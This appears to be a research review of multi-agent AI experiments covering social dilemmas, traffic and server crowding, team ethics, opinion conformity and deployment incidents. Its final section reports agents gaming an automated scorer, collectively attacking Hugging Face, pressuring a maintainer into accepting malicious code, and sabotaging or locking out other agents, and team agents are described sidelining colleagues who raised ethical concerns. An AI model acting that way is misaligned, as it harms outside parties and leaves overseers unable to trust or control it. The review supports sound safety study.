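Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of Collective users. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective, and the high scores in these groups give others a reason to copy their members. A group of 64 almost always has about the same mix of users as the whole population, so this advantage disappears.

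In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to contribute. A contributor in a group of n gets back 2/n of each unit contributed, and so loses half a unit in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. The experiment changes group size and incentive together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The imitation rule assumes that users choose a model only for its payoff, so it leaves out factors such as brand loyalty and switching costs. Users can tell one another which model and attitude they chose and how well it did, but their agents cannot talk, punish one another or sign contracts. Changing the strength of imitation changes the figures, but larger groups still carry a greater risk of a poor outcome. The results are therefore evidence about the direction in which imitation alone shifts outcomes, and Willis and colleagues do not offer them as a forecast.

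The models differed even before any imitation. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's or GPT's strategies collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to about 40%, while Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated often enough to keep welfare fairly high. But a model that does well in one dilemma may do badly in another. In the common-pool game, 64 Collective strategies from Gemini reached only 50%.

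### Contributions that ignore the risk

GovSim, an earlier test in which groups of language-model agents harvest a common resource, drew attention to overuse. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) found that agents can also sacrifice too much. In its 3,950 games, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p.

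If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. If the group meets the target exactly, each keeps 20 on average. Meeting the target is therefore best for the group only when p is above 1/2. Below that, W is highest when nobody contributes, and this is also an equilibrium.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk. At a risk of 10%, that left each player with 20 units instead of an expected 36. Each group in the table had six copies of one model. The last two columns cover eleven risk levels from 0 to 1.

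| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok kept paying after reaching it. Qwen paid its share for nine rounds and then usually stopped, just short of the target. The success rate is therefore a poor substitute for W.

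A strong dislike of risk could explain paying when the risk is 10%, but not when it is zero. At zero risk, a contribution lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody, so the loss does not come from a conflict between individual and global utility. Part of the loss may come from the prompt, which did not state the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, average payments at zero risk fell below 2 units for Claude and Gemini and to 4.8 for Qwen, but Grok still paid 36.7. GPT had paid nothing at zero risk even without this instruction. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which of two strategies paid more, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

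Groups that pay exactly the required amount have no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, but five copies and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation. Players in the same game share the same pool and risk, so whoever contributes less expects to earn more, unless the whole group is certain to lose everything. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely. In a population of 30 that played in random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

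This result need not contradict that of Willis and colleagues, who found that larger groups did worse. They enlarged the groups within a fixed population, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six. Imitation was also much stronger in the study by Huynh and colleagues, where a player had an 88% chance of copying a peer who earned two units more. The winner could change if imitation was weak or if one of the models was removed.

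### Drivers who all expect the same thing

In both studies, some agents gained at others' expense. Agents that reason alike can lose their own utility and the group's at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. If a share p of the drivers use a road, it takes 20 + 80p minutes. The average journey is then

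60 + 160(p − 1/2)²

which is lowest when the drivers split evenly. The even split is also an equilibrium, so self-interest alone gives no reason for a loss. Each agent knew its own last five journeys and received one of four daily messages:

| Message | Average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

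Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the same road, most of them apparently because they expected the others to leave it. None of the ten warned groups escaped this crowding in 100 days. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, each driver on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes but would have taken 26.4 if it alone had switched. This split is far from an equilibrium, so bounds on the price of anarchy do not apply. On the individual capability measure used for delegation games, each of the 47 would score 0 because it made the worse of its two choices.

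Journeys were shorter when only some of the agents were warned. In groups of 20, the average journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of the unwarned agents, which saw only the previous day's travel times, chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with 4% of the warned agents. A mixture of the two types can therefore split almost evenly between the roads.

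The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added about 3 minutes to journeys with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, journeys under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes instead of 92. But GPT-6 Luna agents, at the model's default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip. All the prompts included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the error.

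Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 480 people, who played in 36 groups. Twelve groups consisted of 20 people each, and their journeys averaged 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. The other 240 people played in 24 groups that also included agents, and all of these groups received the tip and the warning:

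| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Everyone did better than in a group made up only of agents, where journeys took about 96 minutes, but people gained most of the benefit. If W is the average journey time, ten agents among 20 drivers do little harm, though the harm would be greater for someone whose assistant is one of those ten.

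The comparison between people and agents is less controlled than the comparison between messages, because only people earned a bonus for short journeys and the all-human, mixed and all-agent groups played at different times.

### Servers left idle

A false expectation about other drivers caused the crowding on the roads. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that accurate information can also cause crowding. In their experiment, sixteen agents each have one job to finish within four rounds. Server A is broken at first but recovers halfway through and can then complete six jobs per round. Server B can always complete two per round. The status report is two rounds old, so it still lists A as unavailable after A recovers.

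At first, the agents all avoided A. In one test, Ezaki and colleagues placed agents in the game just as A recovered, after two rounds in which everyone had used B. No agent tried A in 1,152 decisions made under the ordinary instructions or a reminder of the rules. When agents received a 69-word note explaining that A could recover and a status report with a more detailed layout, 58% of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it. With the same note and a compact report, about 1% did.

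Once they knew that A worked, most agents rushed to it together. In a second test, nine agents have one round left, and all of them see a record of a job that A has just completed. If m of them choose A and b choose B, they complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Seven on A and two on B would complete eight, and no agent could then improve its chances by switching. If all nine choose A, they complete six and B stands idle. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. Nine agents that each chose at random with the best possible odds would average 7.4.

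In the next experiment, Ezaki and colleagues added an unexplained number to each prompt. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in one condition, and each saw a different number in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
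| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when the numbers were the same and 158 when they differed, so the improvement came from variety within each group. But Haiku never changed its choice, and Luna hardly did. Telling these two models that nine agents remained did not solve the problem either.

Crowding is harmful only when it leaves useful capacity idle. If six jobs remained instead of nine, or if the agents had one more round, server A alone could complete as many jobs as both servers together.

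Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

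### Teams that serve one goal and neglect another

Each agent in the server experiment pursued only its own goal. Members of a team share a goal, which removes that source of conflict, but the goal may omit something the designer also wants. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects: a news recommender that could attract more views by spreading misinformation, and a hospital system that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

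Each result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the consulting projects, another language model judged ethics by the principles Anthropic publishes for training its Claude models. Across the 12 tasks, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 averaged higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents.

Shen and colleagues describe a project in which a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead, which scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them loans with automatic refinancing offers, which scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

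The business and ethics scores are two different global utilities. The team reduces the loss if W is the business score and increases it if W is the ethics score. A weighted average of the two would favour the single agent only if ethics had more than about 52% of the weight. Using the lower of the two scores as W would also favour the team. A designer who regards predatory lending as unacceptable at any profit would need a W that rules it out, such as one that rejects every plan below a minimum ethics score.

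Some of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a high ethics score. But about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters also scored 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. On average, they gave team proposals an ethics score of 0.38 and single-agent proposals 0.72.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, completed it without considering who might be harmed. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these agents and stopped including them in later messages. This explanation is less certain than the difference in scores because it comes from reading transcripts.

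The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting projects | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

For the recommender, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap on ethics. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business and ethics conflict, so the results do not show how often teams behave this way in ordinary work.

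In a pricing experiment at Anthropic, the sellers profited directly at the buyers' expense. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list and matched prices to the penny.

### Groups that turn against their own default

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents with no task. Each agent supports one of two opinions. At every step, one randomly chosen agent sees what all the others support and states its own choice, without remembering earlier steps. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

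Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards the first opinion. The group stays where it is, on average, when m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, this equation has a stable solution on each side, so a majority against the bias can sustain itself. The largest bias for which this can happen is

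h_c = s − artanh(s)/β, where s = √(1 − 1/β)

and artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, for example, h_c is about 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.2 can therefore remain about 94% in favour of the opinion it is biased against, while a group with a bias of 0.3 will return to its preferred side.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started out favouring "biological sex classification", almost every group kept that opinion. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B groups always returned to their default on the gender question. About 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the opinion most of its agents started with.

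Temporary pressure can also change a group's opinion permanently. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. They warn that small numbers of such agents can be enough to cause a lasting change, but in their main example this took 35 of them alongside 50 ordinary agents. In the energy example, even 225 had no lasting effect.

A group is "misaligned" here if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. This default opinion is not necessarily right, and the agents receive no payoff for either opinion. The experiment therefore measures a loss only if someone chooses a W that favours the default. It also shows that a group's history can determine which of two stable outcomes it reaches, as in a game with several equilibria.

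### Whether aligned agents form misaligned groups

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default," meaning that a team of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees but points out two weaknesses in the evidence. The studies define alignment in different ways, and none shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

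To support the inference directly, a study would need to show that every agent meets a standard in the situations it faces inside the group, while the group as a whole fails that same standard. Shen and colleagues come closest, because they judge single agents and teams by the same principles, but they measure individual alignment when one agent handles a whole project alone. An agent in a team that stops emailing a colleague who raised an ethical concern may itself be failing the standard. The results for Opus 4.5 fit this reading in two of the three settings, where a newer model nearly closed the gap, but the recommender results do not.

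Whether the inference is true in general depends on whom the agents are aligned with. If each agent is aligned with its own user, the question is already settled in theory, because perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents in the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues can lose almost everything when their users' interests conflict. The Selfish assistants in the study by Willis and colleagues were fairly well aligned in this sense, since they did what their users asked.

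Even if every agent is aligned with W, the group can still fail, as in the climbing game, but only because its members make mistakes, lack information or do not coordinate. Calling such a group misaligned is misleading because its members need better coordination rather than different values.

Großmann's own, more modest conclusion is that safety training, individual preferences and shared objectives do not necessarily produce desirable group behaviour. The experiments do support this conclusion, and it is enough to justify testing groups as well as single agents.

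### Incidents outside controlled experiments

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated extensively. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One agent became a coordinator and issued about 10% of all assignments. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information, sometimes after "recruiter" agents pressured them. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main part of the attack joined in.

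Information that helps everyone but burdens one agent is a public good, and agents often fail to provide public goods. These agents provided one, but for a purpose that OpenAI had not approved and that harmed another company. More cooperation made the outcome worse under any W that counts that harm.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. He also says that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would behave in ordinary use.

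Anderson describes two other incidents. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs, and tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which they gave to other Claude agents. The hackers deliberately exploited the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in teams, that an agent with a narrow task does not see the whole project's purpose.

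The web crawlers that brought down small code-hosting sites come closest to an ordinary commons problem, because nobody intended the harm.

Conflicting instructions have also caused trouble in deployment. Anthropic recreated the problem by telling three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages. At first, no copy had information about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another out. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out and later reversed this. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, removed their malicious code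 and asked a human to decide.
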